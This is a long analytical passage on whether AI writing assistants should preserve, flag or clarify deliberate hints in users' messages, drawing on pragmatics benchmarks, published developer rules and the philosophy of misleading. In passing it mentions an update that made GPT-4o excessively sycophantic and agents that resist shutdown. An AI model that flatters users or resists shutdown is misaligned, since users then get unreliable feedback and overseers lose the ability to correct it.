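An assistant needs three abilities to preserve a hint reliably. It must understand the hint, which for the supplier's message means inferring that phase two is probably late. If it changes the wording, it must reproduce the hint so that the client can still notice it and the supplier can still deny it. It must also be able to tell whether the hint was deliberate, because a supplier who wrote "may need to look again at" out of habit would welcome a plainer sentence. Researchers have tested the first ability far more than the other two.

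### Understanding a hint

Early benchmarks of implied meaning were mostly in English. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2023 researchers had shown that models trained to follow instructions handle implied meaning much better than models without that training. Models still do worse than people on newer, harder tests.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice an implied meaning and then notice when the speaker takes it back. In one example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo should infer that buying the drinks would help. If Aya adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, Bo should drop the idea.

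On invented dialogues like this one, the best model recognised the implied meaning 81% of the time and people 91%. On excerpts from real telephone conversations, the best model scored 60% and people 78%. Scores were lower when the test also required becoming less sure of the implied meaning after the speaker withdrew it. The best model scored 76% on invented dialogues and 40% on real ones, and people scored 90% and 72%.

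Withdrawn hints matter for editing because an assistant can withdraw one by accident. If it adds "Everything remains on track" to the end of the supplier's message, it cancels the hint even if it leaves the original wording unchanged.

Some of the models' success may not come from understanding. Two models correctly judged every item in which "some" implied "not all", even without seeing the sentence in question. A model that takes "some" to mean "not all" by default would do well on the test, but it would misread a tactful speaker who says "some people" hated a poem when everyone did.

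*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question's wording fixed and changes the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" becomes a request to close the window when a timid guest says it to a host sitting in a draught. On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right meaning from five options 67% of the time, compared with 88% for people. Part of the gap arises because Arai and Ren picked many of these items for low agreement between models and people.

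When models made mistakes, they often chose a harsher meaning than people did. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with the groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model took it as a remark about the younger sibling's weakness. An AI assistant with the same tendency might summarise a supplier's courteous message to a client as evasive.

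Singh and colleagues found the opposite mistake in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Four native speakers wrote 578 items to test five open-weight models. When a woman answers an invitation in Hindi with "dekhte hain, try karungi" ("let's see, I'll try"), other Hindi speakers recognise a polite refusal, but models predicted that she would come. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the literal meaning 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

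The two findings differ partly because the tests offered different kinds of wrong options. Most of the wrong options in Arai and Ren's test were implied meanings, so a model that erred would usually be reading too much into the question. Singh and colleagues deliberately included literal meanings as wrong options, but models chose them much more often than chance would predict, so the literal bias in these four languages is real.

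The format of the test also made a large difference. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model overall in Singh and colleagues' test, scored 86% when choosing from four interpretations of a remark, but 43% when deciding whether a given statement followed from the remark, contradicted it or did neither. A writing assistant has an even harder task, because it has no list of interpretations to choose from.

Hints also vary in strength. In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave models 102 English and Korean requests, each with a picture of the scene. The requests were conventional ("Can you open the window?"), strong hints ("I wish we had some fresh air") or mild hints ("The air feels stuffy"). Gemini 3 got 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones right, and GPT-5.2 got 82% and 78%. Average accuracy across all the models was much lower on mild hints, at 45% in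 English and 50% in Korean. In Korean, it had already fallen from 77% on conventional requests to 58% on strong hints.

Kim and colleagues give no human scores for comparison, and the answers may have been easier to guess than intended. Gemini 3 still got about 80% right in both languages when the researchers swapped the pictures at random. None of these four benchmarks includes a GPT model newer than GPT-5.4, so GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

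### Acting on a hint

Users also hint to their assistants. The supplier might type, "I'm not sure the client needs to hear about the subcontractor," and expect the assistant to leave the subcontractor out of the draft.

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this kind of phrasing reduces performance. The researchers took existing tasks for email assistants and had a model reword each request as a hint, a stated need, an observation or an expression of doubt. Another model checked that the new version still asked for the same thing. The tasks came from three benchmarks: 400 questions about the contents of someone's inbox (EnronQA), 50 conversations in which an agent has to use software tools (ToolTalk), and 90 email tasks in a simulated office (WorkBench). The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra.

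| Benchmark | Score with the original request | Change when indirect | Change when formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA | 92.8% | −3.2 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| ToolTalk | 52.7% | −22.4 points | −13.9 points |
| WorkBench | 90.7% | −10.7 points | −12.2 points |

The researchers also tried other styles, such as wordy or emotional requests, and four varieties of English. Among the styles, only indirectness significantly lowered all three scores, though rewording the requests in Colloquial Singapore English also did. Chen and colleagues tested two other models on the first two benchmarks, and indirect requests lowered those models' scores too, though not always significantly.

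The agents mostly failed by doing too little. With indirect requests on ToolTalk, the share of required actions they completed fell by 11.3 percentage points, while the rate of wrong actions did not change significantly. This is easy to overlook because an agent can send a fluent reply and leave part of the job undone. For example, a supplier who skims the draft might not notice that the subcontractor is still in it.

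These benchmarks grade the agent's actions, so an agent that understood a hint but replied "Would you like me to send that?" would fail in the same way as one that missed it. Yet that question could be the best response to someone with a delicate email. Some of the losses may also have another explanation. Many of the formal requests kept the original verb but moved it into a subordinate clause, so agents may struggle with any request that isn't the main point of its sentence.

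### An email game with tactful and blunt judges

Recognising a hint doesn't show that a model can handle a delicate situation. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, the study in which rewrites moved people's emails towards a formal, sympathetic style, tested this with a game. Nguyen and colleagues had players write emails as a human resources officer at an invented company, in five scenarios:

1. Refuse a new engineer's request for a private office without dampening his enthusiasm.
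2. Reconcile two colleagues whose quarrel is sinking an advertising project.
3. Persuade a remote employee with a newborn baby to come back to the office.
4. Find out why a quiet, long-serving engineer is unhappy, when he hasn't worked it out himself.
5. Offer an investor's son his job back, provided that he recognises what went wrong.

GPT-4o played the recipients, replying in character and, in most scenarios, adding their private thoughts. In the last two scenarios, it also invented what happened next. It then judged whether the email had achieved its goal.

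Across more than 600 emails, people passed 23.5% of their attempts. The best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48% and 54%, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as people. Length explains some of the best models' lead. In a comparison where the researchers held models to the length of human emails, Kimi K2 passed 30% and people passed 6%.

The players were also not always trying to be diplomatic. One told the engineer who wanted an office, "thats a you problem". Some grew annoyed after repeated failures and showed it in their emails. The human score is therefore weak evidence of how well an experienced human resources officer would do.

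Emails that a person drafted and a model rewrote sometimes did better than emails written by either alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 40% of the time with their own emails and nearly 100% when rewriting human ones. The advantage was less consistent with other judges. The game also didn't score whether a rewrite kept the player's meaning, so a pass doesn't show that the assistant preserved the sender's message. For example, when one player threatened to fire both colleagues, a model's rewrite opened with the deadline and a word of appreciation, which may be wiser management but may not be what the player meant.

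Nguyen and colleagues defined tact as getting a message across without saying anything unnecessary that could cause trouble later. Gemini 3 Flash scored each paragraph from 1 to 7, with a separate guide for each scenario. In the private-office scenario, any paragraph that mentioned the engineer's salary had to score 1, and offering noise-cancelling headphones as consolation also counted as tactless. Citing three or more specific perks to persuade the new father scored low because it looked desperate. In the rehiring scenario, a soft, apologetic tone counted as tactless and a stern one as tactful.

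The researchers then had judge models of varying strength compare emails in pairs, and used the results to rank the emails. Most of the large disagreements were between weaker and stronger judges. Among emails that two judges ranked more than 20 places apart, those that stronger judges ranked higher averaged 4.27 for tact, compared with 3.84 for those that weaker judges ranked higher. For example, Grok 4 Fast praised an email that brought up the engineer's higher pay, while Gemini 3 Flash called it "slightly condescending and transactional".

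The player's instructions had listed that higher salary as a point in the company's favour, so the tactful writer had to leave out a fact from the brief. An assistant faces the same choice when the supplier's brief mentions a three-week delay and a subcontractor. The stronger judges' preference is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to treat a brief as background rather than a list of things to include.

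The evidence has several weaknesses. The pattern was clear in three of the five scenarios but not in the quarrel or the rehiring. The scoring guides reflect the researchers' view of tact, and some of their rules closely match the points on which the judges disagreed, so the guides may have produced part of the result. No human recipient judged whether any email worked. People checked only the empathy and formality scores, on four emails, and nobody checked the tact scores against human opinion.

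Recognising tact is also different from preferring it. Grok 4 Fast was one of the weaker judges, but when it had the scoring guide, its tact scores mostly agreed well with those of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Du and colleagues similarly found that a model could correctly label a hedge in a medical text and still fail to preserve it. A model may therefore do well on a test of tact and still write a tactless email.

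The game measures how tactfully models write and what kind of tact the judges prefer. It tests whether models understand implied meaning only indirectly, mainly through the unhappy engineer, who complains about noise and office temperature when the real problem is a clash with his younger colleagues.

### Reproducing a hint

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct test of reproduction. It studied whether politeness changes how AI players treat one another in Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out which players are secretly wolves. The researchers had a model rewrite players' remarks using four of Brown and Levinson's strategies: bald speech, positive politeness, negative politeness and hints. The model had to keep the content and the speaker's degree of certainty.

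Two of the researchers checked 52 remarks without knowing which strategy the model had aimed for. They agreed on the category of 43, which gives a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was only 0.14 on whether each remark had kept its meaning, because one researcher judged that many more remarks had lost it than the other did.

Remarks rewritten as hints were the least likely to keep their meaning. Both researchers recognised 9 of the 13 as hints, but they agreed that only one had kept its meaning. One of the 13 turned an accusation that a player was a wolf protecting a partner into "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means." Remarks rewritten with negative politeness kept their meaning in 12 of 13 cases.

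Thirteen hints is a very small sample, and these results may reflect a problem with the question as well as with the model. A hint deliberately leaves its main point unstated, so readers may disagree about whether its meaning has been lost, depending on whether they count what a listener would infer. Anyone checking whether an assistant has preserved the supplier's hint will face the same difficulty, and will need to specify in advance whether "preserved" refers to the words or to what the client would conclude from them.

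Li and colleagues also had the model turn plain statements into hints, but an assistant usually starts with a hint someone else wrote, so translation is closer to its task. Singh and colleagues asked for English translations as well as interpretations, and found that a model's translation scores were a poor guide to whether it understood implied meaning. The automatic scores agreed least with human judgements on implied meaning and on words such as "here" and "tomorrow", where a translation could be fluent and still lose the intended meaning.

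A Japanese benchmark in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can choose words that suit the relationship. In one task, the model has to complete a refusal, and the wrong answers include direct refusals that are grammatical but socially inappropriate. In another, it has to give the verb form that a junior employee should use with a client's senior manager.

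Models can struggle even to recognise such differences in politeness. In *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates in-car assistants, model judges confused two neighbouring levels of Korean politeness, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Their agreement with people on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple program that checks sentence endings.

Models tend to be plain when they speak for themselves. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of their refusals were explicit and none contained a hedge. Li and colleagues similarly found that 88% of the potentially face-threatening remarks in ordinary Werewolf games were bald. A model has good reason to be clear when it declines a user's request, so its refusals don't show that it would be equally blunt when helping someone turn down a wedding invitation, but anyone testing an assistant should still check whether it is.

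### Knowing that it was deliberate

Almost no test measures whether a model can tell a deliberate hint from a careless phrase. Li and colleagues came closest, more or less by accident, when they checked whether GPT-5.6 Luna could label politeness strategies. They used an existing set of remarks about other people's performances, such as recitals. The people who labelled the set knew each speaker's true opinion. If a speaker had privately given a recital 0 out of 3 but said "It was interesting", the labellers counted the remark as a hint.

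GPT-5.6 Luna was given only the remark, without the speaker's private opinion. It recognised all 31 bald comments but only 1 of the 14 hints. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing opinion, which seems right, because people also say "It was interesting" about a recital that interested them. An assistant that receives the supplier's sentence without a brief has the same problem.

If the brief says that phase two will be three weeks late, the assistant is in nearly the same position as the people who knew the ratings. A follow-up test could give a model each speaker's private rating and count how many of the 14 hints it then recognises. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can recognise a speaker's intent, since a speaker can think a recital was bad without wanting anyone to guess.

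### Whether models ask

An assistant that can't tell whether a hint was deliberate could ask. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares the questions that people and models ask while building structures in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder. The researchers took 100 human dialogues, stopped at points where something might need clarifying, and let models respond in place of the builder or architect.

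People hardly ever asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to, and models asked more often. In one conversation, an architect mentioned "the previous one", and the human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. A model given the same conversation asked which of two positions the architect meant. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to make the models' questions more frequent and more relevant, though only one person judged their relevance.

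The human approach is sensible in Minecraft, where moving a block back takes a second. Many of the ambiguous phrases were also harmless, such as "that's perfect" when nothing further depended on what "that" referred to. The same approach is less sensible with an email, which the sender usually can't take back.

Arai and Ren point out that speakers who are being indirect out of politeness often don't welcome requests to clarify. This is a good reason for the client not to reply, "Are you telling me you'll be late?" It applies much less to an assistant that asks the supplier privately before the email goes out, though a supplier who has to answer three questions about every email will soon stop reading the questions.

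Madge and colleagues also found that people rarely asked about a word but did ask about the task, with questions like "Are we repeating the structure?" Models asked about the task less often. An assistant working on the supplier's message needs to ask about the task, such as whether the client should learn about the delay yet. Asking which timing the supplier means would be easier but much less useful.

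## Developers' rules and the case for making a message explicit

A model that understood the supplier's hint perfectly could still need a rule for what to do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, but little in them concerns delicate emails, so applying them to "we may need to look again at the timing" takes some inference.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

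The current version of OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now grouped around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. A model should understand what people want rather than follow their instructions word for word.

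That helps a supplier who types "make this clearer" under a carefully worded hint and doesn't want a confession back. It could also lead a model to decide that the supplier really wants to come clean. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. By the same reasoning, an assistant could tell the employee with the rival offer that her manager may not guess there is one, but it shouldn't add the offer to her email just because she might be glad of it later.

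According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The assistant should therefore give the client's interests some weight, even though the supplier is the user. The norms presumably include ordinary politeness, which is a reason to leave the analyst's apology to the director unchanged. Neither point settles what the assistant should do when the client would want information that the supplier prefers to withhold.

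Under an earlier version of the Spec, which OpenAI (2025) published on October 27, 2025, a model asked to translate or reformat a text was to change only what the user had asked it to. In a chat, it could mention that something else needed changing. In the Spec's example, the model makes the requested change to some code, leaves a probable bug in place and points it out underneath. For the supplier's message, that would mean correcting the spelling, keeping "may", and adding a note that the client might not realise the date is at risk. The rule is less help with "improve this", because it is unclear which changes that request excludes.

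The same version told models to treat private material as confidential when nobody had marked what they could share. OpenAI was mainly worried about software agents leaking data, but the principle also suits a brief that mentions a subcontractor and a three-week delay. But the principle can't apply to the whole brief, because the supplier wrote the brief to tell the assistant what to put in the email.

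Under the 2025 text, the model was by default not allowed to mislead users, developers or third parties, even with white lies. Users could override this default, but only explicitly. In the text's example of a forbidden white lie, the model itself assures a user that his girlfriend will forgive him for cheating. It is less clear how the rule applied to a letter sent in someone else's name. If the rule covered every sentence of such a letter, the model couldn't help anyone write "I'd have loved to come" to a host they dislike.

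OpenAI has since replaced that text, so these clauses may no longer be in force. Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with its predecessor and found the two "philosophically and practically similar", which suggests that the old clauses are still a fair guide to the company's thinking. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email illustrates this, since hardly anyone would object to being warned before sending one. It is much harder to decide what a model should do about a truthful hint that the client may miss.

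### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Under it, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. Both principles favour leaving the supplier's "may" in place.

The standard of honesty Anthropic sets for Claude is higher than most people's. It rules out telling white lies and using technically true statements to create false impressions. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, and it may openly decline to answer, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague.

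This last rule governs Claude's sincere assertions, meaning statements it makes as itself. An assistant that also applied it to its users' letters would strip out every hint. The rule doesn't cover what Anthropic calls performative assertions, such as playing devil's advocate or another character. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz accepts the same exception to his own, similarly strict code. A draft in the supplier's name fits the exception fairly well, because the supplier knows that Claude isn't reporting its own beliefs about phase two.

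The client doesn't know that. Anthropic separately expects Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. Together, these provisions seem to let Claude help a user hint at something but not deceive anyone. They don't specify where hinting becomes deception, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which announced the document, lists balancing honesty with compassion among the difficult trade-offs.

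Microsoft also published a draft code of conduct for AI in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above finishing a task, which has more to do with agents that resist shutdown than with writing letters.

Published rules don't show how models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's Spec discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI concedes that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the Spec. A rule against vagueness in a model's own answers might also unintentionally teach the model to remove vagueness from other people's messages, though nobody seems to have tested this.

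### Four possible defaults

The case for preserving vagueness starts with who is responsible for the message. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), Goffman separated three roles usually grouped as "the speaker": the animator, who produces the words, the author, who chooses them, and the principal, who is committed by them. A writing assistant takes on part of the author's role, but the supplier remains the principal. If the client sues over an admission of delay, it will sue the supplier. UN translators and court interpreters work on much the same basis.

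This argument depends on the writer having chosen the wording deliberately. The hurried supplier didn't, so an assistant that preserves their wording preserves a mistake. The same is true for someone who writes vaguely in a second language because they couldn't find the exact word. A defender can answer that a one-line note would catch most of these cases. That is true where the assistant has somewhere to put a note, but a button in an email program that replaces the text may have no place for one.

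Advocates of plain language would put the reader's understanding first. Under ISO 24495-1 (2023), the international standard for plain language, a document is plain if its intended readers can find what they need, understand it and use it. George Orwell argued in *Politics and the English Language* (1946) that political writers use vague prose to defend what they couldn't defend openly. In *Radical Candor* (2017), Kim Scott describes the "ruinous empathy" of managers who may spare an employee's feelings until they have to fire them. In the appraisal studies by Schaerer and colleagues, employees missed criticism that managers thought they had made clear, which supports her argument. Vagueness also tends to favour whoever knows more, usually the sender.

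But a test based on what readers need assumes that the writer ought to provide it. That is reasonable for tax forms, insurance policies and appraisals, where the writer owes the reader an explanation, but the employee doesn't have to tell her manager about every approach from a competitor. To clarify a message, the assistant also has to know what the clear version is, and Grice's list of possible explanations shows how easily it could pick the wrong one.

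Asking the sender first avoids guesswork, because only the sender knows what they intend. Gur-Arieh and colleagues lean this way, recommending that developers train models to notice when a request has several readings. In 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the one in New York and mention the assumption. But it should find out more before writing a Valentine's card to a user's husband, and a delicate email is closer to that case.

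Asking the user has other problems besides being a nuisance. Yao and colleagues found that people often can't say how direct they want to be. A question can also leave them worse off. Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you want to keep the delay from the client?" and the supplier types "yes". If the dispute reached court, the client's lawyers would find that exchange far more useful than the email. Showing two versions and letting the supplier pick one gets the same answer without a written admission.

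The last position is to adapt the message to the recipient's conventions. The translation theorist Eugene Nida argued in 1964 for "dynamic equivalence", in which readers of a translation relate to it much as the original readers related to the original. By that standard, a hint that a British client would catch needs different wording for a client who wouldn't, and keeping every "may" doesn't make a literal translation more faithful. Erin Meyer's *The Culture Map* (2014) offers a practical variant, advising teams from several cultures to agree to be explicit.

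Lawrence Venuti objected in *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995) that smooth, familiar translations conceal how foreign writers express themselves. The risk is greater in correspondence, where the two sides are trying to get to know each other. An assistant may also have only a surname and an email address to work from, and the recipient may already have adapted to the sender, as the Japanese managers in Adair and colleagues' study did with Americans.

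For an ordinary request to correct or polish, preserving the ambiguity with a note is probably the best of the four options because it is the easiest to undo. The sender can still ask for plainer wording, but can't unsend a message after failing to notice that a hint had become an admission. The case for preserving the ambiguity is weaker when the recipient has a right to the information or when the vague wording would leave them with a false belief.

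### Lying, misleading and insinuating

The philosopher Jennifer Saul gives a careful account of the difference between lying and misleading in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). Roughly, a person lies by saying something they believe to be false in a setting where they are vouching for its truth. Slips of the tongue, metaphor and irony don't count. A person who deliberately misleads gets a false belief across without stating it. Here are some answers the supplier could give when the client asks about the date, supposing that phase two will certainly be late:

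| Supplier's answer | Is the statement true? | What the client will probably conclude | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We'll finish on the 3rd" | No | There is no delay (false) | Lie |
| "We've hit every milestone so far" | Yes | There is no delay (false) | Misleading |
| "We may need to look again at the timing" | Yes | The date is in doubt (true) | Hint |
| "I can't discuss the date before Thursday" | Yes | Something is unsettled (true) | Open withholding |

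On this analysis, the main difference between tact and deception is whether the conclusion that the sender invites is true. The hint is still partly misleading, because "may" suggests that the supplier is unsure when they are certain. This does little harm if the client only needs to know that the date won't hold, but it could be expensive if the client is deciding whether to pay a cancellation fee today.

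Saul argues that misleading someone is not in itself better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a would-be murderer cooks with peanut oil for a guest who is allergic to peanuts, then truthfully tells her that he put no peanuts in the food. Nobody thinks better of him for choosing his words carefully. If Saul is right, an assistant that replaces the lie "We'll finish on the 3rd" with "We've hit every milestone so far" leaves the client just as deceived.

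A traditional reply, which the philosopher Jonathan Adler discussed in 1997, is that people are responsible for their own inferences, so a misled hearer shares some of the blame. In 2025, OpenAI similarly preferred a lie of omission to an outright lie in rare cases where a model had to protect confidential instructions. This traditional reply has some force between professional negotiators, who expect to check what they hear, but very little when the recipient asked a direct question and had no reason to doubt the answer.

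Elisabeth Camp's *Insinuation, Common Ground, and the Conversational Record* (2018) examines insinuation, in which speakers convey a thought but refuse to admit they meant it. As with other deniable hints, both sides often know what the speaker meant, so insinuation needn't deceive anyone, but a hearer who objects risks looking paranoid or pedantic. When insinuation is wrong, it is often because the speaker uses it to do something like smear a colleague or frighten a witness while avoiding responsibility.

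Checking whether the recipient will believe something false won't catch a veiled threat, because the frightened witness has understood it correctly. An assistant also needs to consider what the message would be if the sender wrote it plainly. The employee's hint would become a request for more money, which anyone may make. Other hints would become messages that no assistant should help write.

### Four messages

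A guest who doesn't want to go to a party writes, "That sounds lovely! This month is a bit mad, but let's see." This is a polite no, and a host who shares the convention will read it as one, so the assistant should correct any typos and otherwise leave it alone. But if the host has asked for numbers by Friday, "let's see" may lead them to provide a meal and a chair for someone who isn't coming. The assistant could suggest "I can't make it, but thank you for thinking of me", which refuses clearly without giving a reason. It should also raise the issue when translating for a reader who may take "let's see" literally, as the models did with the Hindi refusal in Singh and colleagues' tests.

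Grice's reference letter is a harder case because it affects someone who will never see it. The teacher doesn't lie, and an experienced reader reaches the conclusion he intends. Yet the convention can hurt a good candidate whose referee was just busy, since a short letter about excellent English looks the same whatever the reason for it. An assistant that finds such a letter thin should tell the referee that readers may take it as a warning. It shouldn't add "I recommend her without reservation", which would make the referee lie, and it shouldn't spell out the referee's doubts unless asked. Referees in England have had a legal reason to be careful since *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer owes a duty of care to a former employee when it writes a reference.

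A warm reference that omits serious complaints can be worse than a cool one. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), the California Supreme Court allowed a student to sue school districts whose officials had praised a former administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct they allegedly knew about. If a brief includes complaints like these and the user wants a letter praising the candidate's rapport with children, the assistant should decline to write it.

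Now suppose that a company has decided to end someone's job on the 30th, and a manager asks for help with this:

> We're reviewing the shape of the team and would love to explore what the future could look like for you.

The employee will wrongly conclude that the outcome is open and may turn down another job because of it. The assistant should recommend stating the decision, the date and what happens next. The manager can still be kind by thanking the employee for their work and offering to talk. The law may also require notice. In the United States, for example, the WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff. If the manager confirms that the aim is to stop the employee from finding out, the assistant shouldn't write the notice that way.

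"We may have to cut your role" is accurate if the company is still consulting its staff and hasn't decided, and changing it to "your job will end on the 30th" would make it false. An assistant that has seen only the draft can't tell whether the company has decided, so it should ask.

The veiled threat comes from a landlord whose tenant has complained to the council: "You have a lovely family. It would be a shame if anything went wrong at the flat." The tenant will correctly understand this as a threat of harm unless the complaint is dropped. The assistant should decline to polish it, because clearer wording wouldn't improve it and smoother wording would only make the threat harder to prove. If the tenant asks for a summary of the day's emails, the assistant should quote those words and mention that they could be a threat, because a summary such as "Your landlord sends his regards to your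 family" would be dangerous.

Some warnings are legitimate and benefit from being explicit. "If we haven't received payment by Friday, we will start a claim in the small claims court" gives a deadline and a lawful consequence, so the recipient can decide what to do. "It would be unfortunate if this had to go further" frightens them without giving them that information.

### When to flag and when to decline

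Physical safety is the strongest reason to interrupt a sender who seems to be vague on purpose. If a caterer drafts an email telling a guest with a nut allergy that the kitchen is "generally careful" with nuts, the assistant should ask whether the food contains any. It should ask even if the caterer only wanted the grammar corrected, because a misreading could cause an allergic reaction, which a later email can't undo.

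Consent requires plain words for a different reason. People can agree only to what they understand, so a clinic that asks patients whether it may "share information with partners in the usual way" gets only weak consent. An assistant could keep the friendly tone and suggest naming the partners and the information. It should be more cautious with legal notices. If a letter ending a tenancy gives no date, the assistant can point this out and suggest checking the local requirements, but it shouldn't declare the letter invalid.

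Outside those areas, much depends on what the recipient will do with a false belief, how much harm that will do, and whether the sender has thought about it. If a supplier hasn't considered that the client might book a crew, the assistant need only add a sentence of warning to the supplier. If the supplier replies that the client should book, because it will then be too late to cancel, the assistant knows that the supplier means to mislead the client. It should refuse to write the misleading part and offer to help with an honest request for more time. Refusing the whole email would often be excessive, since the supplier still has to write to the client.

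Safety can also be a reason to keep a message vague, or even misleading. Someone who is leaving a violent partner may write, "I'm staying at Mum's for a few days, talk soon." The partner will rely on a false belief, as the sender intends. A rule based only on the recipient's beliefs would have the assistant object, perhaps by suggesting that the sender say more clearly where they are going and for how long. The assistant should help with the message as written and add, at most, an offer to help the sender find support.

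## How the behaviour could be trained and checked

The word "may" looks the same whether the writer chose it deliberately or used it carelessly. To train a model to treat the two cases differently, a developer needs two things that ordinary training probably doesn't supply: examples in which the right edit depends on what the sender was trying to do, and a score that falls when an edit defeats that purpose.

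### What raters don't see

Much of a chatbot's style comes from preference training. In its common form, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The raters may be people or a model judge. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number, r, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher numbers. The usual formula for the prediction is:

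> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose 100 raters see the supplier's sentence about phase two and the request "make this clearer". They compare two rewrites, one that keeps the hint and one that plainly admits the delay. If 80 raters choose the plain one, the reward model will learn to score it ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 higher. The raters don't know that the supplier is avoiding an admission, so the plain version gets the same advantage regardless of who wrote the sentence or why. Training then pushes the chatbot towards plain wording for every supplier, including those who chose their words carefully.

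One hypothesis is that preference training leads assistants to remove deliberate vagueness. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing how one model rewrites delicate messages before and after such training. Belem and colleagues list preference training as a possible cause of the certainty distortion they measured, but note that the existing evidence comes from question answering.

Researchers call the wider problem hidden context, which *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses to mean anything that affects a preference but doesn't appear in the data. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that human raters choosing between two answers may agree only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and attributes this to ambiguity in the question. For instance, the better answer to a question about etiquette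 may depend on where the user lives.

Research on hedges partly supports the hypothesis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback used more words that strengthen a claim than words that weaken it, while models without that training did the opposite. The raters behind the training data had tended to reject weak wording rather than favour strong wording. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

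Preference training can also add hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model that describes images used 2.3 times as many hedges after training on a model judge's preferences. The effect therefore seems to depend on the judge's preferences. None of these tests involved a sender with something to protect.

Senders know their own aims, but the training data need ratings from recipients too. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited an AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and about half of those who did said it expressed their view better. Readers who saw both sets of paragraphs without knowing their origin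 thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident and held more extreme opinions, although most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. A supplier might likewise approve a rewrite without realising how a client would take it.

### An early attempt to preserve intentions

The idea of editing a message so that the recipient perceives what the sender intended is older than current chatbots. Fu, Fussell and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Facilitating the Communication of Politeness through Fine-Grained Paraphrasing*, built a system that did this for politeness. It used 18 devices, including apologies, hedges, greetings and "please", and looked for the combination that minimised this gap:

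> gap = | (a₀ + Σa) − (b₀ + Σb) |

The first sum adds up how polite the sender considers each device in the original message, and the second adds up how polite the recipient considers each device in the rewrite. The constants a₀ and b₀ are the sender's and recipient's politeness ratings of a message with no devices.

Suppose both constants are zero. The sender values "could you" at 0.5 and "please" at 0.3, for a total of 0.8. The recipient values them at only 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.3, so the unedited request has a gap of 0.5. If the recipient values thanks at 0.5 and a greeting at 0.3, the system could close the gap by using those instead. It could also exclude devices that would be lost in transmission. For example, Microsoft's translator often dropped "please" and "could you" between English and Chinese.

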